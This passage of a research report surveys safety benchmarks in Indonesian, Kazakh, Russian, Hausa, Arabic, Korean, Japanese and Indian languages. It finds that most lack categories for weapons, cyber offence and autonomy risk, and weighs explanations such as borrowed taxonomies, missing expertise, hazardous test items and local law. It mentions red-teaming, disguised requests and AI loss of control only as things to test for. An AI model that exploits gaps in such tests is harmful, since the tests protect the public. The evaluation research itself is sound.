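An editor adapted IndoSafety's borrowed prompts by replacing American names, measurements and institutions with Indonesian ones. For example, a question about a social security number became one about an Indonesian identity number. The borrowed categories stayed the same, so IndoSafety is at level 1 at most for weapons and cyber offence, and at level 0 for autonomy risk.

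IndoSafety also includes training data, and training on it reduced unsafe answers. Azmi and colleagues trained Sailor2, the least safe of the ten models they had tested, on safe answers to 2,014 prompts in formal Indonesian. The test has 125 prompts on malicious uses, which include illegal activities, unethical behaviour and disinformation. Unsafe answers to these prompts fell from 39 to 1 in formal Indonesian and from 45 to 4 in Javanese, which was not in this training data.

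Safety training can therefore carry over to a related language. It might also carry over to a new topic, such as pathogens, but IndoSafety has no category to test this. All its prompts are straightforward, so it also does not test models on disguised requests.

Singapore has looked at more countries but fewer harms. Its 2025 report describes a red-teaming exercise in which people from nine countries deliberately tried to make models misbehave. The exercise tested only for bias, so it wasn't a broad test of safety and is at level 0 for all three risks. Bias was a reasonable focus for a large exercise across cultures, since people from each country are well placed to recognise stereotypes about it.

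Goloburda, Laiyk and colleagues (2025) built *Qorǵau*, a dataset for Kazakhstan, partly from a Chinese version of Do-Not-Answer. They translated the Chinese questions into English and then into Kazakh and Russian, replacing Chinese names, history and institutions with local ones. A third of the 8,169 questions are new and cover politics, history, ethnic relations, society and human rights in Kazakhstan and Russia.

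Qorǵau has 798 questions on illegal activities, half in Kazakh and half in Russian. In each language, only 132 are direct requests, the same number as in the English original. Another 135 are indirect attacks, and 132 are harmless questions that look dangerous. Years of translating and adapting these questions into new languages have not added a category for weapons or hacking.

GPT-4o judged the answers against a list of criteria for each risk area. In some areas with four to seven criteria, an answer could miss one to three and still count as safe. Goloburda and colleagues chose these limits to match human annotators' judgments. Some tolerance is sensible for questions about ethics, where good answers vary, but it would be risky for weapons, because an answer could fail only the criterion about dangerous details and still pass.

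YandexGPT, from the Russian technology company Yandex, was the safest of the 12 tested models in Russian, with 93.6% safe answers. In English, only 80.3% of its answers were safe. Both figures are averages over all kinds of harm.

Russian developers have published some safety tests of their own. Goloburda and colleagues mention MERA, a Russian benchmark project with datasets for ethics and for honesty, helpfulness and harmfulness. None of these dataset headings mentions the three catastrophic risks. A dataset on harmfulness could still include a few questions about weapons, so we can't assign MERA a level from the headings alone.

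Neither Yandex nor Sber, the Russian bank that also develops language models, is known to have published a test for weapons, cyber offence or autonomy risk. Both companies may have tests they keep private, as KT in Korea does with its attack prompts.

Ashraf and colleagues built an Arabic version of Do-Not-Answer in 2025. According to Azmi and colleagues, it adds categories specific to Arabic language and culture and includes indirect attacks. Unless those additions go beyond culture, the dataset is at the same levels as IndoSafety and Qorǵau. FanarGuard (2026), another Arabic project, is a filter like IndicGuard. Bramhecha and colleagues describe it as culturally aware, which gives little indication of whether it covers weapons.

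The teams behind these datasets overlap. Yuxia Wang is first author on Do-Not-Answer and also worked on the Chinese, Arabic and Kazakh–Russian versions, and Fajri Koto worked on both IndoSafety and Qorǵau. The lack of a weapons category in several languages is therefore closer to one decision repeated across datasets than to several independent judgements that the topic is unimportant.

### Cybercrime in Hausa

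*Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) presents HausaSafeLM, a dataset in Hausa, one of the most widely spoken languages in West Africa. The researchers, based in Cameroon, Nigeria, Germany and Britain, selected about 10,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, an English-language dataset with 19 harm categories, and translated them by machine. People then corrected 3,000 of the translations.

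The team removed copyright, privacy violation, white-collar crime and animal abuse, which it considered specific to the West or unimportant locally. None of these categories concerns a catastrophic risk. The team kept cybercrime and endangering national security.

But the team then merged the remaining 15 categories into six. Cybercrime is now part of "criminal activity", along with economic crime, human trafficking and threats to national security, which moves cyber offence down to level 1. None of the original 19 categories is named for weapons or for AI systems that escape control. The closest to weapons are violence, national security and public health, so HausaSafeLM is at level 1 at most for weapons. It is at level 0 for autonomy risk.

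Lemofouet and colleagues also found that machine translation softened harmful language, so the people who corrected the 3,000 examples had to restore the harmful intent. Nobody did this for the other 7,000. Some requests for help with hacking may therefore have become vague or even harmless, which a category count would not show.

Refusal rates can be misleading. Lemofouet and colleagues gave 500 harmful Hausa prompts to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B before and after safety training in Hausa, and it refused every prompt both times. But an AI judge rated 96.2% of the refusals from before the training as poor Hausa, and that version of the model often failed to engage with the prompt at all. It was also unhelpful with most harmless requests.

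The team concluded that the model looked safe mainly because it was bad at Hausa. A perfect score on a Hausa weapons test could have the same explanation, and the safety might disappear as soon as a developer improved the model's Hausa. Such results are useful only alongside a check that the model can answer ordinary questions in the language.

Lemofouet and colleagues also mention two other African projects from 2026. Afri-Guard covers ten languages, including Hausa, and UbuntuGuard is a safety benchmark. They describe both as culturally informed, but that description doesn't show whether either has a category for weapons or cyberattacks.

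### Inherited and local gaps

The gaps in IndoSafety, Qorǵau and the Arabic dataset come from Do-Not-Answer. HausaSafeLM's gaps on weapons and autonomy come from PKU-SafeRLHF, but HausaSafeLM's own builders merged cybercrime into a broader category. The dataset on Hugging Face has no category for autonomy risk because the lists it follows have none. Unlike the AssurAI team in Korea, which left out cyberattacks, none of these builders deleted a category for a catastrophic risk outright.

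IndicSafe, the Indian ministry's tests and the Singapore exercise cover topics that their builders chose, rather than adapting a general list of harms in this way. The topics they leave out therefore reflect the builders' own priorities.

The teams that borrowed harm lists also changed them, so the gaps they inherited are partly a matter of choice. Azmi and colleagues added seven harm types and Goloburda and colleagues added five, all for regional sensitivities. Both teams checked for what a foreign list had missed about their own countries, which will not reveal a danger that the list misses for every country.

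The table leaves out MERA, FanarGuard and the two other African projects.

| Dataset | Builder | Prompts | Weapons | Cyber offence | Autonomy risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IndicSafe | Pattnayak and Chowdhuri | 6,000 (500 in each of 12 languages) | 1 at most | 1 at most | 0 |
| Inspect India Evals | Indian government | 50 direct harmful requests, plus other tests | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Indic dataset on Hugging Face | unconfirmed | 3,374, all awaiting review | 2 | 1 | 0 |
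| IndicGuard | L3Cube-Labs | about 33,000 per language | unclear | unclear | unclear |
| IndoSafety | Universitas Indonesia and MBZUAI | 2,514 in the first version | 1 at most | 1 at most | 0 |
| Singapore red-teaming exercise | Singapore, with nine countries taking part | no fixed set | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qorǵau | MBZUAI and partners | 8,169 | 1 at most | 1 at most | 0 |
| Arabic version of Do-Not-Answer | Ashraf and colleagues | not compared | 1 at most | 1 at most | probably 0 |
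| HausaSafeLM | AIMS Cameroon and partners | about 10,000 | 1 at most | 1 | 0 |

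## What reviews of many datasets show

The gaps in Japanese, Korean, Indian and other datasets might be typical of safety tests outside English, or they might only reflect which datasets are easiest to find. Reviews that cover dozens of datasets or papers could settle this, but four reviews of safety work beyond English, from 2025 and 2026, have no label or score for weapons, cyber offence or autonomy risk. They show that researchers neglect many languages, but not whether researchers neglect catastrophic risks in those languages. A fifth review compares harm categories, and its results fit the pattern in the individual datasets.

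### Reviews of datasets

Mustafa and Wu (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, compare 27 safety benchmarks and ten general ability benchmarks published between 2019 and 2026. They give each benchmark up to two points on each of nine dimensions, such as whether native speakers wrote the prompts and whether the results appear separately for each language. The safety benchmarks scored highest on reporting results by language (1.44 on average) and lowest on dialects and mixed-language text (0.44). Only seven of the 27 focus on low-resource languages (those with little digital text), compared with nine of the ten ability benchmarks.

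None of the nine dimensions measures which harms a benchmark covers, and Mustafa and Wu state that their scheme "does not classify harms". They recorded how many harm categories each benchmark has but didn't score it, because a longer list isn't necessarily more relevant to local users.

Scores on the closest dimension, "local harm categories", can be higher for work that omits weapons than for work that covers them. A benchmark scores 0 if it applies a Western taxonomy unchanged and 2 if its builders derived categories locally. IndoSafety scored 2 without a weapons category, while DuoGuard, a safety filter presented in *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (2025), scored 0 even though "indiscriminate weapons" is one of its categories. A team could therefore raise its score by replacing a standard list with a local one that leaves weapons out.

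This contrast is fairly reliable. When a second reviewer re-scored 12 of the 37 works, the two reviewers agreed more on local harm categories (0.71, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) than on any other dimension. Agreement across all dimensions was only 0.43.

The list of benchmarks offers some indirect evidence. At least six of the 27 safety benchmarks were designed to cover hate speech or toxic language, so their builders had no reason to include weapons. One of these is AfriHate, which covers 15 African languages. The sample also has large gaps. It includes IndoSafety but omits AnswerCarefully, AssurAI, IndicSafe and Qorǵau. Mustafa and Wu describe Central Asia as largely absent from safety evaluation, even though Qorǵau was built for Kazakhstan.

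Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, sort material by type of harm. They audited 21 resources in Hausa, Swahili and French, which differ greatly in how much safety data they have. They assessed each language within a dataset separately, because a total for 14 languages gives little information about any one of them. This produced 25 entries: seven for Hausa, ten for Swahili and eight for French.

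The audit uses six harm types: hate speech, harassment, self-harm, extremism, sexual content and misinformation. French and Swahili each had material written or collected in the language itself for four of these, and Hausa had it for two. The team found no self-harm material in Hausa, not even a translation.

A Hausa dataset about nerve agents or hacking would not change these counts, because Onuoha and colleagues mark any label outside the six types as "out-of-framework". They also set aside tests of AI agents, where a test of autonomy risk would most likely appear. They found one such test in Swahili, to which Kenya's AI safety institute contributed, but it covers fraud and leaks of sensitive information. They warn that someone who hears of it might wrongly conclude that AI safety in Swahili has been dealt with.

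Weapons coverage probably differs within the sample in a way that the six types don't show. One of the French resources is part of PolyGuard, which applies the MLCommons taxonomy in 17 languages, according to Mustafa and Wu. That taxonomy includes indiscriminate weapons, but PolyGuard doesn't cover Hausa or Swahili.

This would be easy to check for the whole sample. Onuoha and colleagues kept each dataset's original harm labels word for word and released the full record, so another researcher could add columns for the three catastrophic risks. The result would still be limited, because the team found its datasets through targeted searches and by following citations, and thinks it probably missed some.

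### Reviews of research papers

*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) is a systematic review by a team that includes some of the HausaSafeLM researchers. The team started with about 1,500 papers and narrowed them to 242 by removing duplicates and filtering by keyword. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 then selected 70 of these, and the team kept 50.

The review sorts the studies into four themes: training methods, safety risks, benchmarks, and how well safety carries over between languages. It lists benchmarks by region, including IndicSafe, IndoSafety and Qorǵau, and concludes that there are fewer for African languages than for those of other multilingual regions. It does not break the benchmarks down by type of harm.

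Relabelling the 50 studies would not fully solve the problem, because the search was more likely to find papers on other topics. The search terms include "jailbreak" and "toxicity" but nothing specific to weapons, cyberattacks or dangerous capabilities. Lemofouet and colleagues also accepted only papers written in English that focused mainly on safety, robustness, toxicity or content moderation. A study that used Hindi questions to test a model's knowledge of pathogens might not have come up, or might have failed the screening.

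*The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) examines how far safety research centres on English. It draws on nearly 300 papers from 2020 to 2024 with "safe" or "safety" in the abstract, all from Association for Computational Linguistics conferences and workshops. About 28% were not about the safety of language models. The yearly counts for the rest add up to 169 papers on English alone and 49 that covered at least one other language. English appeared nearly ten times as often as Chinese, the next most studied language.

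Yong and colleagues sorted the papers into jailbreaking attacks, toxicity and bias, factual errors, privacy, policy, and alignment. They used "alignment" broadly, for work that spans several topics or fits none of the others. A paper on bioweapons would probably count as jailbreaking or alignment, so this survey can't show a lack of such papers either.

Non-English papers on weapons would be rare in the survey even if researchers neglected weapons equally in every language. If 5% of safety papers in every language were about weapons, we would expect about eight among the 169 English papers and two or three among the other 49. The chance of finding none among the 49 would be 0.95^49, or about 8%. To show that weapons get less attention outside English, a review would have to compare the share of weapons papers in English with the share in other languages.

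### A comparison of harm categories

*Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to answering the question. This review from Poland's NASK research institute covers 43 studies published between June 2021 and June 2025 and records which safety categories each one used. Toxicity was the most common, with 21 papers cited for it. Criminal activities, discrimination and stereotypes, and mental health were also common.

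None of the common categories is a catastrophic risk. This agrees with the Frontier Model Forum's finding that multilingual benchmarks concentrate on toxicity, hate speech and child safety.

Some datasets may still include uncommon categories. The schemes in the 43 studies have from one to 44 categories, and a list of 44 could easily include weapons. "Criminal activities" may also include hacking, which would put a dataset at level 1 for cyber offence. Krasnodębska and colleagues say they left out papers that covered only one language, which would exclude most national datasets.

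They found that studies name and define their categories so differently that the datasets are hard to combine. To help, they propose a common taxonomy, match each study's categories to it and publish the extracted data. A reviewer could also start from existing broader headings. Krasnodębska and colleagues mention a 2024 survey of AI safety by Shi and colleagues that has misuse and autonomous AI risks among its four main areas.

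| Review | Sample | What it sorts by | Can it detect missing catastrophic-risk categories? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mustafa and Wu | 37 benchmarks, 27 of them on safety | nine scores for design and reporting | no |
| Onuoha and colleagues | 21 resources in three languages | six everyday harm types | no, but its records would allow it |
| Lemofouet and colleagues | 50 studies | four research themes | no |
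| Yong and colleagues | nearly 300 papers before exclusions | six safety topics | no |
| Krasnodębska and colleagues | 43 studies | harm categories | partly |

### Do large multilingual benchmarks do better?

A team building a benchmark for a dozen languages may have more resources than one building for a single country, and could use them to cover more kinds of harm. *LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is a good test of this. It has 45,000 entries in 12 languages, including Arabic, Bengali, Korean, Malay and Russian. Its taxonomy has 23 subtypes in five domains: crimes and illegal activities, fairness and discrimination, explicit content, privacy and property, and harm and misuse.

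None of LinguaSafe's five domains is specifically about weapons, cyber offence or autonomy risk, so any coverage must come from the subtypes. If LinguaSafe had a separate subtype for weapons or hacking, it would be at level 2, no higher than AssurAI for weapons or the Indian ministry's tests for cyber offence.

Even then, the scores would not show how a model handles either danger, because results are reported by domain and language, not by subtype. Scores can differ widely between domains, as with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 1.8 on privacy and property but 17.1 on crimes and illegal activities (lower is safer). Each domain has four or five subtypes on average, so a model could do much worse on one than its domain score suggests.

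Other large benchmarks also cover more languages without adding many categories. *BabelSafe* (2026) lists 14 categories each for XSafety, which has 28,000 items in ten languages, and PolyGuardPrompts, which has 29,000 items in 17 languages. Do-Not-Answer already had 12 harm types for its 939 English questions.

The choice of taxonomy matters more than the number of languages. Builders who adopt the MLCommons list get a weapons category, although they may not report results for it. *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (2025) describes a multilingual competition to detect unsafe answers, which used an early MLCommons list of seven hazards that included CBRNE. Competitors only had to label each answer safe or unsafe, so a system could miss every dangerous answer about weapons and still score well.

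*SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026), which covers only Arabic, makes better use of the MLCommons list. The team, with members in Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Britain and the United States, checked 8,270 harmful prompts by hand and put each into Modern Standard Arabic and five regional varieties. The benchmark's weapons category explicitly covers CBRN, so it is at level 2 for weapons, an exception among Arabic datasets. Unlike the Indian dataset on Hugging Face, it doesn't depend on prompts still awaiting review. It is at level 1 at most for cyber offence, because hacking has no category of its own, and at level 0 for autonomy risk.

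Abdelnasser and colleagues also measure how much more a model's failure rate rises in a particular category than it does overall when users switch to a dialect. If the rate rose by 5 percentage points overall when users switched from standard to Egyptian Arabic, but by 15 points for weapons, the measure for weapons would be 10 points. This would tell a developer to look at weapons, which the overall score alone would not.

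### What counting categories can show

Counting a dataset's categories shows which harms its builders chose to name. If a published test has no category for autonomy risk, for example, it was not designed to measure that risk. Companies may still have tested for it privately, and a dataset without a weapons category may contain a few weapons prompts under another heading.

Counts can also overstate coverage, because a category may have few usable prompts. Onuoha and colleagues found that only 300 of the 986 Hausa items described in the paper on TukaBench, a test of attacks on models in African languages, had been released. A count based on the paper would therefore include 686 items that nobody outside the team can use.

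Translation errors can make existing prompts less reliable tests. Ning and colleagues checked samples of LinguaSafe and found errors in 71% of the unrevised machine translations into Bengali, compared with 12% after automated revision and human review. If a request about explosives no longer makes sense in Bengali, a model's response to it is weak evidence of whether the model would refuse a clear request.

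Datasets that share material also shouldn't count as independent evidence. Onuoha and colleagues traced the same pool of Swahili tweets through four datasets, each with different labels. The datasets descended from Do-Not-Answer shouldn't count as independent evidence either.

Finally, a count treats all categories as equally serious. Ning and colleagues try to correct for this by grading the severity of each prompt, but their top grade covers everything from a single violent crime to terrorism. The grades also make only a modest difference to the score. In the multiple-choice half of the test, where a model must pick out unsafe prompts, top-grade prompts have a weight of 1, medium ones 0.8 and mild ones 0.6. Missing two mildly controversial prompts therefore adds more to a model's error count than missing one about terrorism.

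## Why dataset builders leave these categories out

Dataset builders usually explain what they put into a safety test, but rarely what they left out. When they do give reasons, they mostly say they wanted to cover everyday questions or topics that matter in their own country. Other possible reasons are immature methods, a shortage of experts, the danger of the test items, and local law. These could explain the missing capability and uplift tests quite well, but they are weaker explanations for the missing refusal prompts, which are easy to write and need not contain anything dangerous.

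### Everyday questions and local relevance

Japan had no broad safety dataset when Suzuki and colleagues began AnswerCarefully, so they wanted to collect varied data quickly. In slides from a July 2025 symposium, they describe the questions as fairly simple ones that an ordinary user might think of, not specialists' attempts to break a model. They borrowed the categories from Do-Not-Answer because it had the most comprehensive list they knew of. They therefore left out misuse by experts deliberately, but the dataset lacks a CBRN category because the borrowed list had none.

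In their slides, Suzuki and colleagues also acknowledge that categories from earlier research may not reflect real risks. They would like to use companies' records of what people actually ask chatbots. That would make the questions more realistic but would probably add few about weapons of mass destruction. Such records show which harms are common, but catastrophic risks matter because of their severity.

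The team called its everyday focus an initial attempt, but none of the plans in its slides fifteen months after the first release mentioned CBRN, cyber offence or autonomy risk. The plans included regionally sensitive questions, harmless questions that models wrongly refuse, images, fact-checking, and tests for flattery and misleading arguments. They also included automatically generated attacks over several turns, which would bring the dataset closer to covering deliberate misuse.

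In Korea, Lim and colleagues state that they did not aim for a comprehensive taxonomy when they built AssurAI. Specialists in AI, education and psychology chose its 35 risk factors based on whether each risk is internationally recognised, whether it matters in Korean society, and how easy it is to write data for.

These criteria don't explain well why AssurAI has no category for cyberattacks. Hacking is a problem in Korea too, and a request for malware is no harder to write than one for help modifying a gun. The team also kept "competitive dynamics", a factor about AI companies monopolising markets, even though harmful requests for it seem much harder to write. KT, which also drew on AIR 2024, kept cyberattacks.

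The team's make-up may be a better explanation. Lim and colleagues name three fields, none of which is computer security. Five research laboratories divided the risk factors according to their expertise, so a topic that no laboratory covered could easily have been left out. This is an inference, because the paper does not discuss the categories that the team rejected.

### The argument that the methods are immature

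The most developed argument for setting catastrophic risks aside comes from a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses. Cohere (2025), in *The Cohere Secure AI Frontier Model Framework*, argues roughly as follows:

- Studies of whether models will gain catastrophic abilities, and whether real harm would follow, often lack a clear account of who would do what and how. Their methods are also new and not very transparent.
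- Studies of biological weapons look at access to information but not at the other steps between information and an attack. They also don't systematically compare a model with other sources, such as the internet.
- A developer should therefore concentrate on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today".

Cohere ranks harms by their likelihood and severity for its business customers. Discrimination in summaries of job applications rates high on both. Malware rates high to very high on severity but low on likelihood, because employers control how their staff use company software. Cohere says the same harms would have a different risk profile in a consumer chatbot. This reasoning therefore applies less to regional developers, since a Hindi or Arabic model that anyone can download has no employer overseeing its users.

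Stelling and colleagues reply that leaving out a risk well established in the literature "carries a high burden of proof". They wanted Cohere to cite the studies it had in mind and explain those studies' limitations, and they scored its justification for the exclusion at 10%. Cohere's framework scored 8% overall, the lowest of the twelve they assessed.

Cohere has a point about uplift. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include companies that test for these risks, also describes the science of evaluation as still maturing. It recommends human uplift studies over fixed sets of questions and answers.

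Methods have developed since Cohere wrote its framework. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) proposes explicit criteria for when a model gives too much help, and compares them with the policies of large developers. Meta's policy measures uplift against textbooks, the internet and existing AI, the kind of comparison Cohere found missing. But the companies still differ on what to measure. One criterion is whether a model can give scientific instruction. Amazon's policy covers this explicitly, OpenAI's covers it partly, and Google DeepMind's has no equivalent.

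Even if Cohere is right about uplift studies, its argument does not apply to refusal tests. A developer who has decided that a model should not explain how to make a nerve agent can count how often it does so without knowing how much the explanation would help an attacker. Uncertainty about how likely an attack is also does not show that one is unlikely.

Neither Suzuki and colleagues nor Lim and colleagues make Cohere's argument. It could support their choices, but there is no sign that it was their reason.

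### Expertise and cost

A good weapons evaluation in Bengali needs people who know both Bengali and the science, because they have to read the model's answers and judge whether the steps would work. The Frontier Model Forum therefore calls native fluency necessary but not sufficient, and wants developers to invest in training people with both skills.

Uplift studies also need a separate baseline for each language. If reliable technical information is easy to find in English but scarce in Bengali, the same answer could help someone who reads only Bengali much more than it helps an English speaker. Risk also depends on local controls. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a country with weak rules on access to biological materials, where an answer that seems low-risk elsewhere could be a real help to an attacker.

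Most multilingual safety teams have expertise in fields other than weapons science. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), which tests for local harms in ten countries, had two annotators per country. Each had to be a native speaker with a degree, at least 15 years' residence in the country, and expertise in AI safety, responsible AI, law, linguistics, social science or computer science. The accepted fields did not include chemistry, biology or nuclear science.

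Some teams have far less expertise. One person wrote all the prompts for *Beyond English and Evasion* (2026), a benchmark of disguised harmful requests in Chinese. The main annotator was an undergraduate in communication, and the team lists the lack of cybersecurity training as a limitation.

Expert time is also expensive. Lim and colleagues describe a trade-off in which experts write better data but crowd workers write more of it for less money. *BabelSafe*, a benchmark based on AI regulations, paid ordinary annotators $12 an hour and legal professionals $30. A pathogen specialist fluent in Kazakh would probably cost more and might be impossible to find.

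However, two recent projects show that a team can include weapons in a refusal test without such specialists:

- *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a benchmark that combines text and images, has a category for instructions on CBRN weapons and improvised explosives. In Bangladesh, three volunteers who spoke Bengali did the annotation after training in the rating procedure.
- *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) presents safety data generated from templates, with weapons and cyber crime among the harms. The team recruited people with professional experience in AI safety or content moderation to check items in 60 languages, and paid none of them.

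These checks were small. *How I Aligned Your Model* used 40 items per language, half of them harmful. If those 20 were spread evenly over the eight or so types of harm the team gives as examples, each language would have two or three items about weapons. That may be enough to notice that a template produces unnatural Swahili, but not to measure how a model handles weapons requests in Swahili.

Non-specialists can usually recognise a clear refusal and a harmful request, but partial answers still need an expert.

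A shortage of experts is a good explanation for the lack of uplift studies, but not for the lack of refusal prompts. It also does little to explain the lack of autonomy tests, which mainly require engineers who can give an AI agent tools and a task and then observe what it does. The language of the instructions may matter, but a lack of fluency is not the main obstacle.

The Frontier Model Forum suggests dividing languages into tiers to make the best use of scarce experts. High-priority languages would get full capability tests, others would get basic ones, and low-resource languages would get a minimum level of safety testing and targeted research. Tests of attacks on safeguards would cover more languages, because an attacker can choose any language in which a model is weak. A regional developer whose language is in the lowest tier could therefore expect refusal tests, but perhaps not an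 uplift study.

### Dangerous test items and private tests

A detailed test item can itself be dangerous. To test whether a model can correct a mistake in a procedure for making a pathogen more infectious, a tester has to describe the procedure and know the correction. Publishing the item would give both to anyone who read it.

Working in more languages increases the risk that hazardous test items leak. The Frontier Model Forum warns that this can happen through translators, machine translation services and annotation platforms not vetted for such material. It also notes that export-control law may limit who can see the items. In the United States, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations cover military technology, and the Export Administration Regulations cover civilian technology with military uses. An American company may therefore need legal advice, and perhaps a licence, before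 it sends technical questions to a translator abroad.

Export controls better explain why American companies don't share their tests than why regional developers don't write their own. A Korean laboratory with Korean chemists could write test items without importing any from the United States, although it might have to follow similar rules at home.

The danger also depends on the kind of test. A refusal prompt can ask for help with a chemical weapon without naming any ingredients, and the reference answer can be a refusal. AssurAI, KSAFE-MM and SalamahBench all have public weapons categories. A team can also keep its test items private while disclosing that it tests for the risk, as MLCommons does with half of AILuminate.

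Neither Suzuki et al. nor Lim et al. mention dangerous content or export law as a reason for their choice of categories. Suzuki et al. wanted a dataset that anyone could use to make Japanese models safer, which would have been a good reason to leave out detailed weapons questions, but not simple ones.

Private testing complicates the picture further. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers increasingly keep tests for CBRN and advanced cyber risks private. This protects the items, and it also stops models from learning the answers during training. Translated tests are especially exposed to that problem: if a model has seen the English original, its score on a Tamil version may be too high. (Private testing also suits the Forum's members in another way, because outsiders can't check the results.)

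The absence of a public weapons test is therefore only weak evidence that a developer does no testing. But a private programme would usually leave some public signs:

- **A frontier safety framework** that covers the risk.
- **A model report** that names the risk and gives an overall result. The Frontier Model Forum recommends publishing the methods, the assumptions about attackers and the aggregate results while keeping the items private.
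- **A research paper without its prompts.** *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* (2025) describes its methods in detail but withholds the full prompt set because the content is sensitive.
- **Joint work with an AI safety institute.** Singapore's institute led a test of safeguards in ten languages with partners from Japan, South Korea, Kenya and elsewhere, and published a report. The Frontier Model Forum considers such institutes well placed to bring together local experts and provide secure facilities.
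- **Recruitment** of chemists, biologists or security specialists who speak the language.

The technical reports from KT and LG, for example, both describe in-house tests. No comparable sign is known from Yandex or Sber.

How much to conclude from silence depends on how likely a developer with a private test would be to mention it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 30% of regional developers have a private weapons test. If 60% of those developers would say so in public, then a silent developer has about a 15% chance of having one:

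0.3 × 0.4 / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7) ≈ 0.15

If only 10% would say so, the chance is about 28%, and we have learned almost nothing from the silence. A missing weapons result is therefore more informative for a company that publishes long technical reports than for one that publishes very little.

### What local AI laws require

Local law might also explain the gaps, if builders test for what their governments regulate. *BabelSafe* is useful for checking this because it took its categories from AI laws and official policies instead of a general list of harms. OpenAI's GPT-5 extracted the safety rules from each article of these documents in the original language, then merged the rules into categories. Legal professionals compared samples with the original texts and rated the match at 4.4 out of 5 on average.

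The first version covered 14 languages. The current one has 13 language settings, based on 17 official sources, and no longer includes Hindi. For six of the first version's languages, the table shows the headings closest to the three catastrophic risks.

| List | Categories | Closest heading | Rules under it |
|---|---|---|---|
| English (United States) | 14 | National security and dual-use controls | 12 |
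| Portuguese (Brazil) | 19 | Autonomous weapons and military use | 1 |
| French | 19 | General-purpose models and systemic risks | 4 |
| Japanese | 7 | Ban on improper and criminal use | 3 |
| Korean | 7 | Safety, impact assessment and risk management | 6 |
| Turkish | 6 | High-risk systems | 2 |

Only the American heading clearly points towards help with weapons, since "dual-use" refers to civilian technology that also has military uses. The Brazilian heading concerns AI-controlled weapons, not chatbots that help someone build a weapon. Criminal use in the Japanese list could include weapons and hacking, but that would be level 1 at most. The Korean and Turkish headings mention none of the three risks.

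Several lists, including the Arabic, Dutch, Italian and Spanish, have headings on cybersecurity, but these generally concern how well an AI system resists attack rather than whether it helps a user attack someone else. Many European headings on human oversight are about keeping a person in charge of a system and don't cover systems that resist correction.

The Dutch, German and Italian lists follow the EU's AI Act, and so does much of the French list, but only the French list has a heading for systemic risks, so the lists don't depend on the law alone. Chance is an unlikely cause, because the *BabelSafe* team repeated the extraction five times for French and Dutch, and every category remained. The choice of documents and articles may explain the difference.

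Dataset builders who work only from AI regulations can also miss serious crimes. Governments generally ban chemical weapons and hacking through criminal law and arms-control law, which apply whether or not the offender uses AI.

Law-based lists also cover matters that ordinary harm lists leave out. *BabelSafe* tested Llama Guard 4 on requests that broke the rules, and it recognised 30% of the plain ones and 16% of those disguised as professional enquiries. Many of the rules concern matters such as documentation and market access, which a filter for harmful content was not built to recognise. A developer who wants to cover both legal duties and weapons would need to combine the two kinds of list.

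#### Korea and India

South Korea's AI Basic Act, a binding law, took effect in January 2026. Its strictest safety duties apply to AI systems trained with at least 10^26 floating-point operations, or basic calculations. Operators of these systems may have to manage risks throughout the system's life, protect users and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT, according to the law firm Cooley's overview, *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). The Act also applies to foreign systems that affect users in Korea.

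The threshold of 10^26 operations is very high for a regional developer. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, so a model with 100 billion parameters would need about 170 trillion tokens to reach it. Meta used about 15 trillion for Llama 3.1. In September 2025, Asia Business Daily reported that no model, Korean or foreign, had met the threshold, although the government expected some to. Larger foreign models may have passed it since.

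The government can also designate a system below the threshold as high-risk, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, an analysis of the draft rules. The accompanying guidelines are not binding. The US International Trade Administration says the ministry is generally postponing investigations and fines for at least a year, except after serious harm such as a death.

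The Korean rules mostly describe a process. ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* explains that developers must rank risks by severity and likelihood, reduce them and then repeat the assessment. They must also prepare for incidents, such as loss of control over a system. The rules therefore treat autonomy risk as something to respond to, not as a category of test prompts. A developer could decide that severe risks require a weapons test, but these summaries of the rules don't mention a specific one.

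India has no equivalent law. The AI governance guidelines its government issued in November 2025 are voluntary, so developers don't have to run any of these tests. The early Hindi list in *BabelSafe* can't fill the gap, because it follows European law and even includes the EU's "notified bodies", which certify products. The New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments of February 2026 call for better evaluations, but the Frontier Model Forum describes their aim as covering under-represented languages and cultures. More tests in Indian languages would meet that aim even if none dealt with weapons.

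Elsewhere, lawmakers have addressed catastrophic risks more directly by regulating the largest developers. Stelling and colleagues point to the EU's AI Act, which sets duties for general-purpose models with systemic risks, and California's SB-53, which requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks. Under SB-53, a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each breach of its own framework. These laws give large companies, but not a university team in Jakarta or Astana, a reason to test for weapons risks.

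No regional builder is known to have cited the lack of a legal duty as a reason for leaving out a catastrophic risk. Where law has clearly influenced datasets, it has mostly led builders to add categories about speech, as in IndicSafe and LG's taxonomy.

### Which explanation fits which dataset

Scope is the only explanation that dataset builders document, and they seldom apply it to a particular missing category. Their use of borrowed category lists is also well documented, but this explains only where a gap came from, not why the team left it open. Expertise, dangerous content and law remain inferred explanations for the datasets below. These concerns may well have discouraged anyone from starting a more ambitious test, in which case there would be no paper explaining why.

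| Dataset | Main gap | Explanation that fits best | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnswerCarefully | CBRN, autonomy | everyday questions and a borrowed list | stated by the builders |
| AssurAI | cyber offence, autonomy | selection by experts from other fields | selection criteria stated, effect inferred |
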